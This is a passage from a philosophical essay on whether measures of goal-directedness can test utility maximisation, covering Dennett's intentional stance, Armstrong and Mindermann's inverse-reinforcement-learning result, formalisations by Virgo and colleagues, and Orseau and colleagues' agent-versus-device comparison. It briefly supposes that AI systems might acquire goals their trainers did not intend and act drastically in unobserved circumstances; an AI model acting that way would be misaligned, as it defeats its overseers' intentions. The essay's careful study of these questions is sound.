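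Clark Glymour gave a general condition for such cases, which he called bootstrapping, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). A test may use a hypothesis to calculate the quantities the hypothesis mentions, as long as other possible data, put through the same calculation, would have contradicted it. For example, suppose a physicist is testing the law that pressure times volume, divided by absolute temperature, is constant for a sealed sample of gas. She measures all three quantities once and uses the law to calculate the constant. This first measurement can't contradict the law, because some constant always fits a single measurement. Once she has calculated the constant, a second measurement at another temperature can contradict the law.

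We can do the same with a mouse and three chambers, A, B and C. We assume that the mouse maximises a utility function over the chambers and that no two chambers tie. If it picks A over B, then A has higher utility than B. If it picks B over C, then B has higher utility than C. Both inferences assume maximisation, and together they predict that the mouse will pick A over C. If it picks C instead, no such utility function fits its choices, so we can refute the assumption of maximisation even though the test relies on it.

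Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, so if we allow such functions, the third choice can't contradict the assumption that the mouse maximises. We made that assumption in both versions, but the test became worthless only in the second, where we allowed those functions.

A test that an agent could fail may still be easy to pass. With three chambers there are eight possible patterns of choice between pairs, and six of them fit some ranking, so a mouse choosing at random would pass 75% of the time. With five chambers there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which 120 fit a ranking, so the same mouse would pass about 12% of the time.

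### Three questions for any measure

Before accepting a measure of goal-directedness as a test of maximisation, then, we should ask:

1. Could the result have been negative?
2. Does the measurement assume maximisation?
3. Does a non-maximising rival get an equally developed model?

One way to answer the first question is to apply the measure to a case where there should be nothing to find. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported that certain elements gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory didn't see the flashes. James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal conditions with conditions in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. A measure that gives a coin-tossing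 mouse a high score likewise indicates goal-directedness where there is none.

If the measurement does assume maximisation, whether the test is circular depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Doboszewski and Elder note that astronomers who assume relativity's description of the space around a black hole can't use the result to test relativity, but may still use it to learn how gas falls in. Similarly, we can assume that a chess engine maximises something in order to ask whether it is trying to win quickly or just to win, but we can't then cite the answer as evidence that it maximises. To get such evidence, we might borrow two of the strategies Doboszewski and Elder describe. We could weaken the assumption and see how much the result changes, or add a parameter for departures from the theory. For a mouse, the parameter could measure how strongly habit influences its moves, with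 zero meaning that it only maximises. We could then check whether zero or some other value fits the data better.

The third question follows from Kuhn's view that measurements can test a theory only in comparison with an alternative. Franklin describes an experiment that is fair to both Newton's mechanics and Einstein's. The experimenter chooses two objects that fly apart at equal speeds when a spring between them expands, fires one at the other so that they bounce off without losing energy, and measures the angle between their paths. Newton's mechanics predicts 90 degrees and Einstein's predicts less. Supporters of the two theories mean different things by "mass", but they agree on how to choose the objects, how to measure the angle and what each theory predicts. When physicists did this with protons, the angle was less than 90 degrees.

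Comparing a carefully fitted utility function with random choice is a weak test of whether an agent maximises something. If the utility function predicts the behaviour better, this shows that the behaviour has some pattern, but habits produce patterns too. A fair rival might be a set of habits with as many adjustable parameters, fitted to the same trials and scored on the same new ones.

### Does dependence on a model rule out objective measurement?

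Rajcic and Søgaard would probably say that a measure can pass all three questions and still not be objective. They start from Dennett's intentional stance, on which several attributions of goals can be equally valid at once if each predicts well in its own context. On this view, a goal-directedness score measures the relation between a system and the framework someone used to model it. They warn that we will find intentional behaviour if we look for it. They also object to particular measures, including MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness), and report that they failed to identify networks' goals from their weights.

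One of their examples shows how much the framework can matter. Two mice compete for a piece of cheese, and one moves away from it. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. A model with only one decision-maker cannot represent bluffing, so it would count the move as evidence against the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese.

They are right that such scores depend on a model, but temperature readings did too. Regnault's reading of 360.5 reflected the relation between a hot bath and some mercury in a particular kind of glass. He discovered that the glass mattered by comparing instruments, and then chose an instrument that depended less on such details. We could likewise discover that the one-mouse model was wrong if the mouse went straight to the cheese whenever it was alone. So the fact that a score depends on a model alone doesn't show that the score can't be objective.

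Saying that the score describes a relation doesn't help either. A car's speed is relative to the road, and everyone who measures it that way should get the same answer. Similarly, if we state which utility functions we considered and how we scored them, anyone with the same data can check the result. But they can't conclude that the system would get the same score with a different list of utility functions.

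Their stronger argument is that several attributions of goals can be equally valid. Regnault could treat disagreement between thermometers as a sign of error because he assumed that a body has only one temperature. If a system can have several equally correct sets of goals, two measures may disagree without either being faulty, so comparability is no longer a reasonable standard.

This is a real difference from temperature, but it's unclear how large. "The mouse wants this piece of cheese" and "the mouse wants any cheese" may predict equally well until someone swaps the cheese. If two attributions each work only in their own context, a third may work in both, and we would have reason to prefer it. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion holds only if some conflicting attributions remain equally good however many experiments we run. That could be true of some systems and false of others.

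Agreement between measures with different assumptions would be evidence that the result doesn't depend on those assumptions. Kao (2015), in *A new role for data in the philosophy of science*, argues that data initially justify a claim only if one's background theory is right, but that this condition drops away when people who started from different theories converge on the same view. One of her examples is thermometry. If a compression measure and a causal one ranked many unfamiliar systems in the same order, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to either framework. If they disagreed, they might still be measuring different things. A bucket of lukewarm water holds more heat than a cup of boiling water although its temperature is lower, and "goal-directedness" may similarly cover several quantities.

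Psychological testing is probably a closer comparison than thermometry, and the argument there is still going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joel Michell's complaint that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantitative without seriously testing this. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that researchers do test this assumption when they fit a statistical model, because the model can fail to fit. Borsboom also proposes that for a test to be valid, the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. By that standard, predicting behaviour well isn't enough to show that someone has measured a goal.

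Rajcic and Søgaard can accept the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions openly and stick to suitable settings. They would rather put systems in realistic simulations and watch how behaviour such as persistence develops. But an observer would still need some theory of goals to decide what the system is persisting in.

Before anyone had a thermometer, people agreed that boiling water was hotter than ice, so they could tell that an instrument ranking ice as hotter was broken. Most people would likewise call a mouse more goal-directed than a stone. They agree much less about where a language model ranks, so they have less to check a new measure against when applying it to AI.

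## Attribute goals by the intentional stance

People attribute goals to animals without any instrument. We imagine what a mouse wants, expect it to act accordingly, and are usually right. Dennett's intentional stance turns this habit into a procedure. The formal measures based on description length and on entropy are both partly based on the intentional stance, so its assumptions matter for them too.

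### How to predict a mouse

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, happens to use a mouse as an example. It can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. To predict its next move, we:

1. decide to treat the mouse as a rational agent;
2. work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can see (cat on the left, cheese on the right);
3. work out what it ought to want (to eat the cheese and avoid the cat);
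4. predict that it will do whatever is most reasonable given those beliefs and desires, which is to go right.

Then we watch the mouse. If predictions of this kind keep coming true, we keep the attribution.

Dennett has a rule for what a system ought to believe, in the second step, and another for what it ought to desire, in the third. We attribute to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, so we assume the mouse knows about the cat but not the number of floorboards. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that the mouse smells cheese on an empty plate. For desires, we begin with the obvious ones, like survival, food and comfort, and add whatever the system believes to be a means to them. Strange or self-destructive desires also need a special explanation.

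Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. People resort to the intentional stance when the other two are impractical. Someone playing against a good chess computer can't trace its circuits or follow its program, but she can predict its play by asking what the best move would be. This often narrows a large number of legal moves to about half a dozen plausible ones.

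### Rationality goes in at the first step

The first of these steps assumes that the mouse is rational, so following them does not show that it is. *Intentional Systems* defines rationality as optimal design relative to some goals, some constraints and the information the system has.

Suppose the mouse goes left, towards the cat. As Duhem would expect, we can blame any of several assumptions. Dennett observes that people first revise what they took the mouse to know or want, and question its rationality only after many failures. If a person's behaviour is unpredictable enough, those around her may stop assuming she is rational, and rely on known patterns in how she responds instead of reasoning about what she wants.

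The revisions are hard to check separately because beliefs and desires depend on each other. Standing under a tree suggests that a man believes it's raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. To find evidence that he wants to stay dry, we have to assume something about what he believes. Dennett admits that this is circular and says that it is no accident. He thinks we can constrain these attributions by looking at the creature's evident needs and the regularities in its behaviour, and by assuming that natural selection has designed it well.

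He also accepts that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology", because it presupposes rationality and doesn't explain it. For example, he predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction could fail, though he would bet on it succeeding. But it would hold equally well for Martian mathematicians, however their brains worked, so we learn nothing from its success about how anyone reaches the answer.

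### A pattern anyone can bet on

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that goals need not be a matter of opinion even if adopting the stance is optional, because a pattern can be real whether or not anyone has noticed it. He uses pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, to which a program has added random errors. We can describe a picture by listing all 900 dots, or we can write "blocks of ten, except for dots 57, 88" and so on. If the second description is shorter, the picture contains a real pattern. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that the second description saves nothing, so there is no pattern.

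Dennett applies the same standard to goals. A bettor who attributes the right goals will make money, even if she has to allow for errors. The mouse goes to the cheese four times in five, so the forecaster who gave the cheese 80% did better than the one who always gave it 50%, and anyone who does the calculation will find the same gap. Astrologers also believe that they see patterns in human affairs, but he remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

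The gap can be enormous even when we know all the physics. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by one fixed rule, and we could in principle build a working computer out of them. A self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need roughly ten trillion cells. If the computer were running a chess program, we could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for thousands of steps, or by looking for a good move. The second method would sometimes fail, since the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine. But someone who used only the first method would miss a real pattern.

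However, the same behaviour may contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her well over the years, but they disagree about some cases, including whether she will kill herself. Whoever is wrong can attribute the failure to noise, as the other did the last time they disagreed. Dennett thinks that if neither can find anything in the failures that would improve his account, no deeper fact makes one of them right.

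The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of stating the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones would place different bets. He therefore treats predictive success as defensible "in coldly objective terms", while leaving the choice between equally successful patterns to the observer. That answers the claim that goals depend entirely on the observer, but it doesn't establish that a system maximises anything, because a bettor could also make money by predicting its habits.

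### Knowing the goals in advance

For mice, evolution supports the rules about what a system ought to want, because mice that didn't want food left few descendants. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that the intentional stance yields predictions only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know this about people and familiar artefacts such as chess programs, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. We wanted to learn from a theory of agency whether we can extend our ideas about human goals to such a network.

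If a goal has to be something we can state briefly, there are few candidates, and we can try them in turn. This helps, but it replaces Dennett's rule with a different assumption about which goals are likely, and "stay on the left" is as brief as "get the cheese". We also can't assume that a network's goal is whatever its trainers rewarded, even though it has a history of training much as a mouse has a history of selection, because people who worry about AI often worry that training will produce goals the trainers didn't intend.

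Rohin Shah raises a related problem in the discussion below *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett for alignment researchers. Risk arguments involve predicting that a system will do something drastic in circumstances nobody has observed. If "agent" just means "something we can predict well by taking the intentional stance", then calling a system an agent means only that the stance has worked well so far. That gives no reason to expect it to keep working in such different circumstances. jbkjr answered that we could demand a model that also predicts well in new situations, and that building one would take further assumptions about the system's inner workings. Shah agreed. So any reason to expect the stance to keep working would have to come from something else, such as what we know about the mechanism or how training shapes it.

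### Cheese-lovers and cheese-haters

Even unlimited observation in every possible setting wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone finds rewarding from their behaviour.

They treat a policy as the joint product of a reward function, which assigns a value to what happens, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Write *R* for the reward function, *p* for the planner and π for the policy:

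$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees at most the policy π and wants to know the reward function *R*. If she knew that the planner was perfectly rational, she could at least rule out every reward function for which π isn't optimal. But people plan badly in systematic ways, so she has to infer the planner as well, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

Let the rational planner choose the policy with the highest expected reward, and let an anti-rational planner choose the one with the lowest. Now reverse the sign of every reward. The policy that was best is now worst, so the anti-rational planner picks it:

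$$p_{\text{anti}}(-R) = p_{\text{rational}}(R)$$

| Planner | Reward for getting the cheese | Reward for missing it | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | +1 | −1 | Goes to the cheese |
| Picks the worst policy | −1 | +1 | Goes to the cheese |
| Goes to the cheese whatever the rewards | Any | Any | Goes to the cheese |

The first mouse loves cheese and is good at getting it. The second hates cheese and always does what it will like least. The two will still act alike if we add walls, move the cheese or bring in a cat, because the equation holds in every environment. They also act alike if both make mistakes one time in five, so a forecaster who treats a mouse as the second kind scores just as well as one who treats it as the first.

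Most people would say that the cheese-lover is the simpler explanation. But reversing two signs takes only a few extra symbols, which is hardly a decisive difference in simplicity. The mouse in the third row is a bigger problem. Let *K* stand for the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. From any planner and reward function we can compute the policy, so a description of the pair is always a description of the policy too. Conversely, given the policy, we can describe a planner that ignores its rewards and simply produces that policy, and pair it with a reward of zero. Therefore

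$$K(p_{\pi}, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_2$$

where *p*<sub>π</sub> is the planner that always gives π, and the constants cover a few fixed instructions. So the true pair can never be much simpler than one in which the system wants nothing, and it may be a lot more complicated if the true planner is full of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true pair from others that would be costly to act on. Somebody who believed in the cheese-hater and wanted to be kind to the mouse would take its cheese away, which leaves a cheese-lover with −1 instead of +1.

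"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that we need simple "normative" assumptions to infer an agent's preferences, and that observation alone can't supply them. Dennett's rules are assumptions of this kind. The first step of his procedure, treating the agent as rational, fixes the planner, which is how the agent turns its goals into actions. His rule about desires then leads us to say that a mouse wants food rather than that it hates food.

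Dennett has an answer to the general worry about rival interpretations. A simple thermostat's internal states could equally well be about the temperature of a room, the water in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what we connect it to. If we give it eyes, ears and the ability to shop around for fuel, fewer of these interpretations will fit. Dennett thinks that for something as complicated as a person, practically only one is left, just as a long coded message is unlikely to have two sensible solutions. This works against interpretations that confuse rooms with water tanks, but not against the cheese-hater interpretation, which fits however complicated the mouse becomes.

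Dennett could still refuse to count the cheese-hater as a rival. In *Intentional Systems* he argues that nothing could have mostly false beliefs, because states that didn't generally suit the environment wouldn't count as beliefs. Similarly, we might say that a state which reliably drives a mouse towards cheese can't be a hatred of cheese. That seems a reasonable way to use the word "desire", but it makes "the mouse pursues what it desires" true by definition, so no experiment on mice can support it.

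### Reading beliefs off a machine

A group of researchers including Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor has tried to make the stance mathematically precise. They ask when we can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether it "really" is one. Instead of checking how well the attribution predicts, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from complete knowledge of a machine's workings and check whether its internal states can stand for beliefs. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.)

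The machine has an internal state that determines its output and changes when an input arrives. An interpretation assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for hidden facts about the world. The interpretation is valid only if, whenever an input changes the state, the new state's probabilities are those that Bayes' rule gives when the old ones are updated on that input. The output must also be the best action given those probabilities and some reward.

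As an illustration, consider a toy mouse with a counter inside. The cheese stays on one side, and the toy has a nose that points to the correct side 80% of the time. The counter *n* goes up by one for each "left" signal and down by one for each "right" signal. After every signal the toy faces left if *n* is positive and right if it is negative. We can interpret the counter as the belief

$$P(\text{cheese on the left}) = \frac{4^n}{1 + 4^n}$$

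This gives 0.5 at zero, 0.8 at one and about 0.94 at two. Each "left" signal is four times as likely if the cheese is on the left, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four. Adding one to the counter does the same. If the toy earns a reward for facing the cheese, its output is also optimal, and the toy passes both checks.

The toy also passes them under other interpretations. We could say that it believes its nose is wrong 80% of the time and wants to face away from the cheese. After a "left" signal, it would think the cheese is probably on the right and face left to avoid it. Under this interpretation the toy is perfectly rational but misinformed, which Biehl and Virgo allow because they require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another but not necessarily correct. Assuming rationality therefore doesn't determine the goal unless we also assume something about beliefs, as Dennett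 does when he attributes mostly true ones.

A specific interpretation can fail. If the toy remembered only its last signal, two "left" signals would leave it in the same state as one, and the belief that the cheese never moves wouldn't update correctly. But we could still interpret the toy as rational by supposing it believes that somebody moves the cheese at random before each signal, so only the last signal matters. The test can fail only if someone says beforehand which beliefs are allowed.

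McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal workings and consider only its policy, meaning how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They describe a goal and a set of beliefs together, as an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal. A system fits the description if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The system may never find out whether it has succeeded, and the imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

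The attributed beliefs follow a version of Bayes' rule, but they depend partly on what the observer thinks the system wants. For example, a system might make a first move that succeeds nine times in ten, but be unable to tell whether it worked. Action A would now bring a second success if the first move succeeded, but only action B would work if it failed. A system that cares about succeeding at least once should always choose B. An observer can describe it as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, even though it probably has.

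McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least a trivial description of this sort, and that a policy is the only optimal one for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. The earlier construction of a utility function for any policy used the same trick, which here covers beliefs as well as goals. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of no-go theorem. We can't recognise agents by checking whether their policy is the only optimal one for some goal, because this is true of every deterministic policy, including that of a mouse that always turns left.

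Limited memory can make a random policy uniquely optimal. Suppose a mouse passes two identical junctions, can't remember whether it has already passed one, and will find cheese only by turning at the second. If it always turns, it turns too early, and if it never turns, it misses the cheese. Turning half the time gives it a one in four chance, and no other policy available to a mouse with this memory does as well. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help explain why some attributions are better than others. Their framework can't explain this yet, which they call a crucial omission because Dennett's point was that the stance is far more useful for some systems than for others.

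In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) write that their results call into question whether this kind of test can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. The doubt is justified if an agent is anything that behaves optimally for some goal and some beliefs, because everything then counts as an agent. They contrast their approach with one that starts by defining a class of agents and a class of non-agents. A researcher who does that can tell the two classes apart, but her verdict will depend on how she chose them.

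### Could the mouse have failed?

Dennett saw how easily we could use his procedure to count something as a rational agent. He says we could treat the lectern in his lecture hall as one that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and its staying put would fit that description. He rules the lectern out because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so the attribution gave us no new predictive power.

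This suggests how to make a negative result possible. Before the trial, the observer writes down what the mouse believes and wants, how often it will slip up, and what it will therefore do, and she can't revise the list afterwards. The mouse that always turns left would then not count as seeking cheese. Dennett thinks we can refute an interpretation even without such a rule, by forcing its defenders into absurdities. His example is someone who insists that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't think the gun was loaded. But fixing the attribution in advance is safer, because people may disagree about which excuses are absurd.

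Dennett's approach doesn't assume maximisation, because his standard of rationality is less demanding than expected utility theory. He asks for the most reasonable action, which we can often work out without numbers. The mouse between the cat and the cheese should go right under almost any theory of choice, including one that allows incomplete preferences. So even many successful predictions would support expected-utility maximisation only if expected utility theory predicted something that looser standards of rationality didn't. The as-if papers, by contrast, assume that agents maximise expected reward or the probability of success, so they are less able to test maximisation.

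*Intentional Systems* contains a good experiment for the third question, which is about rivals. A mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for a food reward. We move the bar an inch further away. If the mouse has learned only a sequence of bodily movements, it will take four steps and jab its nose into the air. If it wants food and believes that pressing the bar brings it, it will take a fifth step. Dennett expects the fifth step, and uses the example against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires.

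Skinner's side could revise its hypothesis to say that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down. Dennett replies with the example of a man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If the man had learned to pick the picture that is really longer, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, shouldn't fool him. Presumably it will, because he acts on what he believes. But a behaviourist could revise the hypothesis again and say that the man has learned to respond to how long the pictures look, which predicts the same mistake without attributing a goal. With enough amendments, a rule can match every prediction made by attributing a goal, and vice versa, so a fair comparison has to penalise amendments on both sides.

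## Compare the description of an agent with that of a device

If both sides can keep amending their hypotheses, we need some way to penalise them for it. Orseau and colleagues do this with probability. Their method in effect compares the predictions of two forecasters, one who thinks the system follows a rule and one who thinks it pursues a goal. Each has to divide her probability among all the rules or goals she allows, so the more behaviours she is ready to explain, the less probability she can give to the one that occurs.

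### Two forecasters

The device forecaster lists the input-output rules that the system might follow and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Her probability for a sequence of moves is the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules give it, which statisticians call a mixture:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* stands for everything the system has observed, *y* for everything it has done, and *w*<sub>d</sub> for the weight of rule *d*.

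The agent forecaster lists utility functions instead. For each one, she works out the best move in every situation. She then assumes that the system makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the remaining moves. She doesn't know the error rate ε, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. This gives a probability π<sub>u</sub> for each utility function *u*, and she averages these too:

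$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

An observer who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases as well as on the behaviour.

### Probabilities as lengths

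The method belongs to the compression family because we can convert any probability into a description length. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. The ideal length for a message of probability *p* is −log *p*, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The description length of all the moves is the log-probability score from the mouse example, added up over the moves and with its sign reversed, so lower is now better.

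The first time a situation comes up, Orseau and colleagues' device forecaster gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the system makes the same move every time in that situation, the forecaster gives that move a probability of 2/5 on the second occasion and 1/2 on the third, so the loss falls to 0.92 and then 0.69 nats as the forecaster learns the rule. A rule that distinguishes more situations requires more of these high-loss early guesses, so the forecaster needs no separate penalty for complicated rules.

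A one-nat difference in length multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter description by about 2.7, and a ten-nat difference multiplies them by about 22,000.

### Walks on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose its paths themselves, so they knew what each one was meant to look like. The agent forecaster covered four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device forecaster covered rules that choose the triangle's next move based on its last move and whatever is in the cell in front of it. These two factors combine into 24 situations, and a rule can assign any of the four moves to each.

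These are the costs in nats. The odds follow from the difference between the two costs.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
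| Random, 100 moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

(For the wall-following path the paper prints a gap of 17.24 nats, although its own two costs differ by 25.46. The device wins either way.)

The verdicts are the ones most people would give, but the odds don't measure how goal-directed the triangle is. The detour took 66 moves where 36 would have been enough, yet it produced much better odds for the agent than the direct path did, because a longer path provides more evidence. The agent forecaster also predicted the detour poorly, though better than the device forecaster. She gave the triangle's actual moves a probability of about 34% on average, compared with 28% for the device forecaster and 25% for blind guessing.

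The random path shows the same thing more clearly. Both forecasters did worse than blind guessing, which would have given a total log loss of 138.63 nats over 100 moves. Bayes' rule still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because the method assumes that one of the two mixtures is right.

### A change of goal

In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device forecaster's log loss is 64.49 nats. An agent forecaster who assumes a fixed goal has to treat much of the path as error, so her log loss is 92.14 nats. The odds are then about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

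Psychologists had pointed out that people often change goals on the way, so Orseau and colleagues also tried an agent forecaster who allows for this. At step *t* she assigns a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to a change of goal. If the goal never changes, this adds at most 4.6 nats to her log loss over 100 moves. On this path it reduces her log loss from 92.14 to 30.30 nats. The odds are now about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

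So the same moves give overwhelming evidence for either verdict, depending on whether the observer thought beforehand that agents might change their minds. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people do change their minds, and Orseau and colleagues report that allowing for it made little difference on the other paths. But they gave the device forecaster no similar option. She could have allowed the triangle to switch from one set of reflexes to another halfway through, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it stops following a wall and crosses the room. We don't know how much of the 34-nat gap that would have closed.

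The trial also hardly supports the claim that agents maximise a single, stable utility function. The system dropped one goal for another halfway to the first, and the forecaster who assumed such a function did worst of the three. Describing the system as an agent gave the best predictions only after the definition of "agent" had become weaker.

### What the observer decides beforehand

The comparison depends most on the list of goals. Naming one balloon out of four takes 1.39 nats. With about 3,800 equally weighted goals, naming the right one would take 6.85 nats more, which would cancel the agent description's advantage on the direct path, as long as none of the new goals predicted the path equally well. The list could easily get that long, because we can divide "reach the balloon" into ever finer goals, just as Rajcic and Søgaard divide winning a tennis match by margin or time.

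Adding a single goal can have the opposite effect. Suppose we add "keep circling" to the four balloons as a fifth goal, and it always makes exactly one move the best. The triangle made that move all 25 times. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of such a run is 1/26, so describing it takes 3.26 nats, and picking one goal out of five takes another 1.61. The total of 4.87 nats is far below the device's 18.01, so the circling triangle would now be classed as an agent, at odds of about 500,000 to one. The method allows this goal, because utility functions in the general version of the theory can depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and so include one that rewards a system for doing whatever it does.

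The agent forecaster also assumes that there is only one way to pursue a goal, which is to make the best move except for random slips. A satisficer that accepted any route of up to 70 moves would have taken the detour without making a mistake, but she would see it as a maximiser that keeps slipping. And since the error rate can be as high as 1, her mixture includes systems that never make the best move. If our one-move mouse avoided the cheese in all twenty trials, it would get the same score for the goal "get the cheese" as a mouse that found it every time.

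The device forecaster can use only the triangle's last move and one cell of the grid, while the agent forecaster has the whole map. If we gave the device a sensor for the direction of the nearest balloon, "move towards the balloon" would be a simple reflex, and on open ground it would predict the same moves as the goal does. Orseau and colleagues' example of a borderline case is the thermostat, for which "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short descriptions.

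The even prior is also a choice. Someone who thinks only one system in a thousand is an agent would still put the probability that the triangle is an agent slightly below one half after watching it go straight to the balloon.

### Each description contains the other

To avoid choosing lists, Orseau and colleagues consider letting the device forecaster use every rule that a computer can follow. She writes each rule as a program in some fixed language and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is known as a Solomonoff or universal prior. The agent forecaster can weight her utility functions in the same way.

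But a program for pursuing goals is also a program. A planner is a routine that computes the best move for whatever goal it is given. Any goal combined with a planner forms an input-output rule, so the combination is already on the device forecaster's list. Her description of the system is therefore longer than the agent forecaster's by at most the length of the planner, which acts as an interpreter for goals.

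Armstrong and Mindermann supply the converse. For any policy, we can write a reward function that gives 1 for the move the policy makes and 0 for any other. A planner that looks no further than the next reward will then reproduce the policy. (Orseau and colleagues' agents look further ahead, but we can get the same result with a reward that stops for good after the first departure.) So the agent description can't be much longer than the device description either. If *L*<sub>d</sub> and *L*<sub>g</sub> are the lengths of the shortest device and agent descriptions, then

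$$-c' \le L_d - L_g \le c$$

where *c* is the length of the planner and *c*′ is the length of the instructions for turning a policy into a reward.

Neither constant depends on how long we watch. The gap between the two forecasters we are comparing stops growing once they predict equally well, and what remains reflects the lengths of a few programs in the language we happened to pick. Orseau and colleagues rightly say that a universal prior's influence on predictions soon fades, because a forecaster that starts with the wrong weights quickly learns which program fits. Both of our forecasters learn this way, but learning doesn't remove the gap. If the language had a built-in instruction for finding the best route, the planner might take ten bits, and no behaviour could then favour the agent by more than about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the difference between two languages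 can be arbitrarily large, and that which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

One remedy is to penalise running time too, using a speed prior. A device with a planner hidden inside it then gets a lower weight, because planning is slow. But the agent forecaster computes the best moves for each goal before the running time is counted, so its planning isn't penalised. Orseau and colleagues warn that if we can rewrite every device as an agent, everything may now look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a double penalty on goals, giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>. The weight of a 20-bit goal would fall from about one in a million to about one in a trillion.

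They offer the doubling only as an example, and don't argue for two over any other factor. We could set the factor by trial and error, raising it until stones and wall-followers come out as devices. But we would then be relying on our prior opinion about which things are agents, and would have to apply the measure to new cases before we could claim to have tested anything. McGregor and colleagues cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that has to overcome their no-go theorem about deterministic policies. The short list of goals overcomes it in the grid trials, but a universal prior brings back all the goals the list excluded.

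### Is maximising the same thing as compressing?

There may be a more direct connection between utility and description length. John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that we can turn any utility function over states of the world into a code. Give each state *s* the probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{U(s)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of *e*<sup>U(s)</sup> over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the code for *s* is then

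$$-\ln P(s) = \ln Z - U(s)$$

Since ln *Z* is fixed, raising expected utility by some amount shortens the average description by the same amount. For the mouse that values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, the codes for those outcomes are 0.13 and 2.13 nats long, and its expected utility and average code length always add up to ln *Z*, which is 1.13. A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five has an expected utility of 0.6 and an average code length of 0.53. The coin-tossing mouse has an expected utility of 0 and an average code length of 1.13.

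The conversion also works in reverse, since the logarithm of any probability distribution can serve as a utility function. Converting utilities to probabilities requires *Z* to be finite, which is guaranteed if the world has finitely many states. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses ideas from neuroscience to describe the same equivalence for utilities over observations. For example, a creature whose "goal distribution" is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

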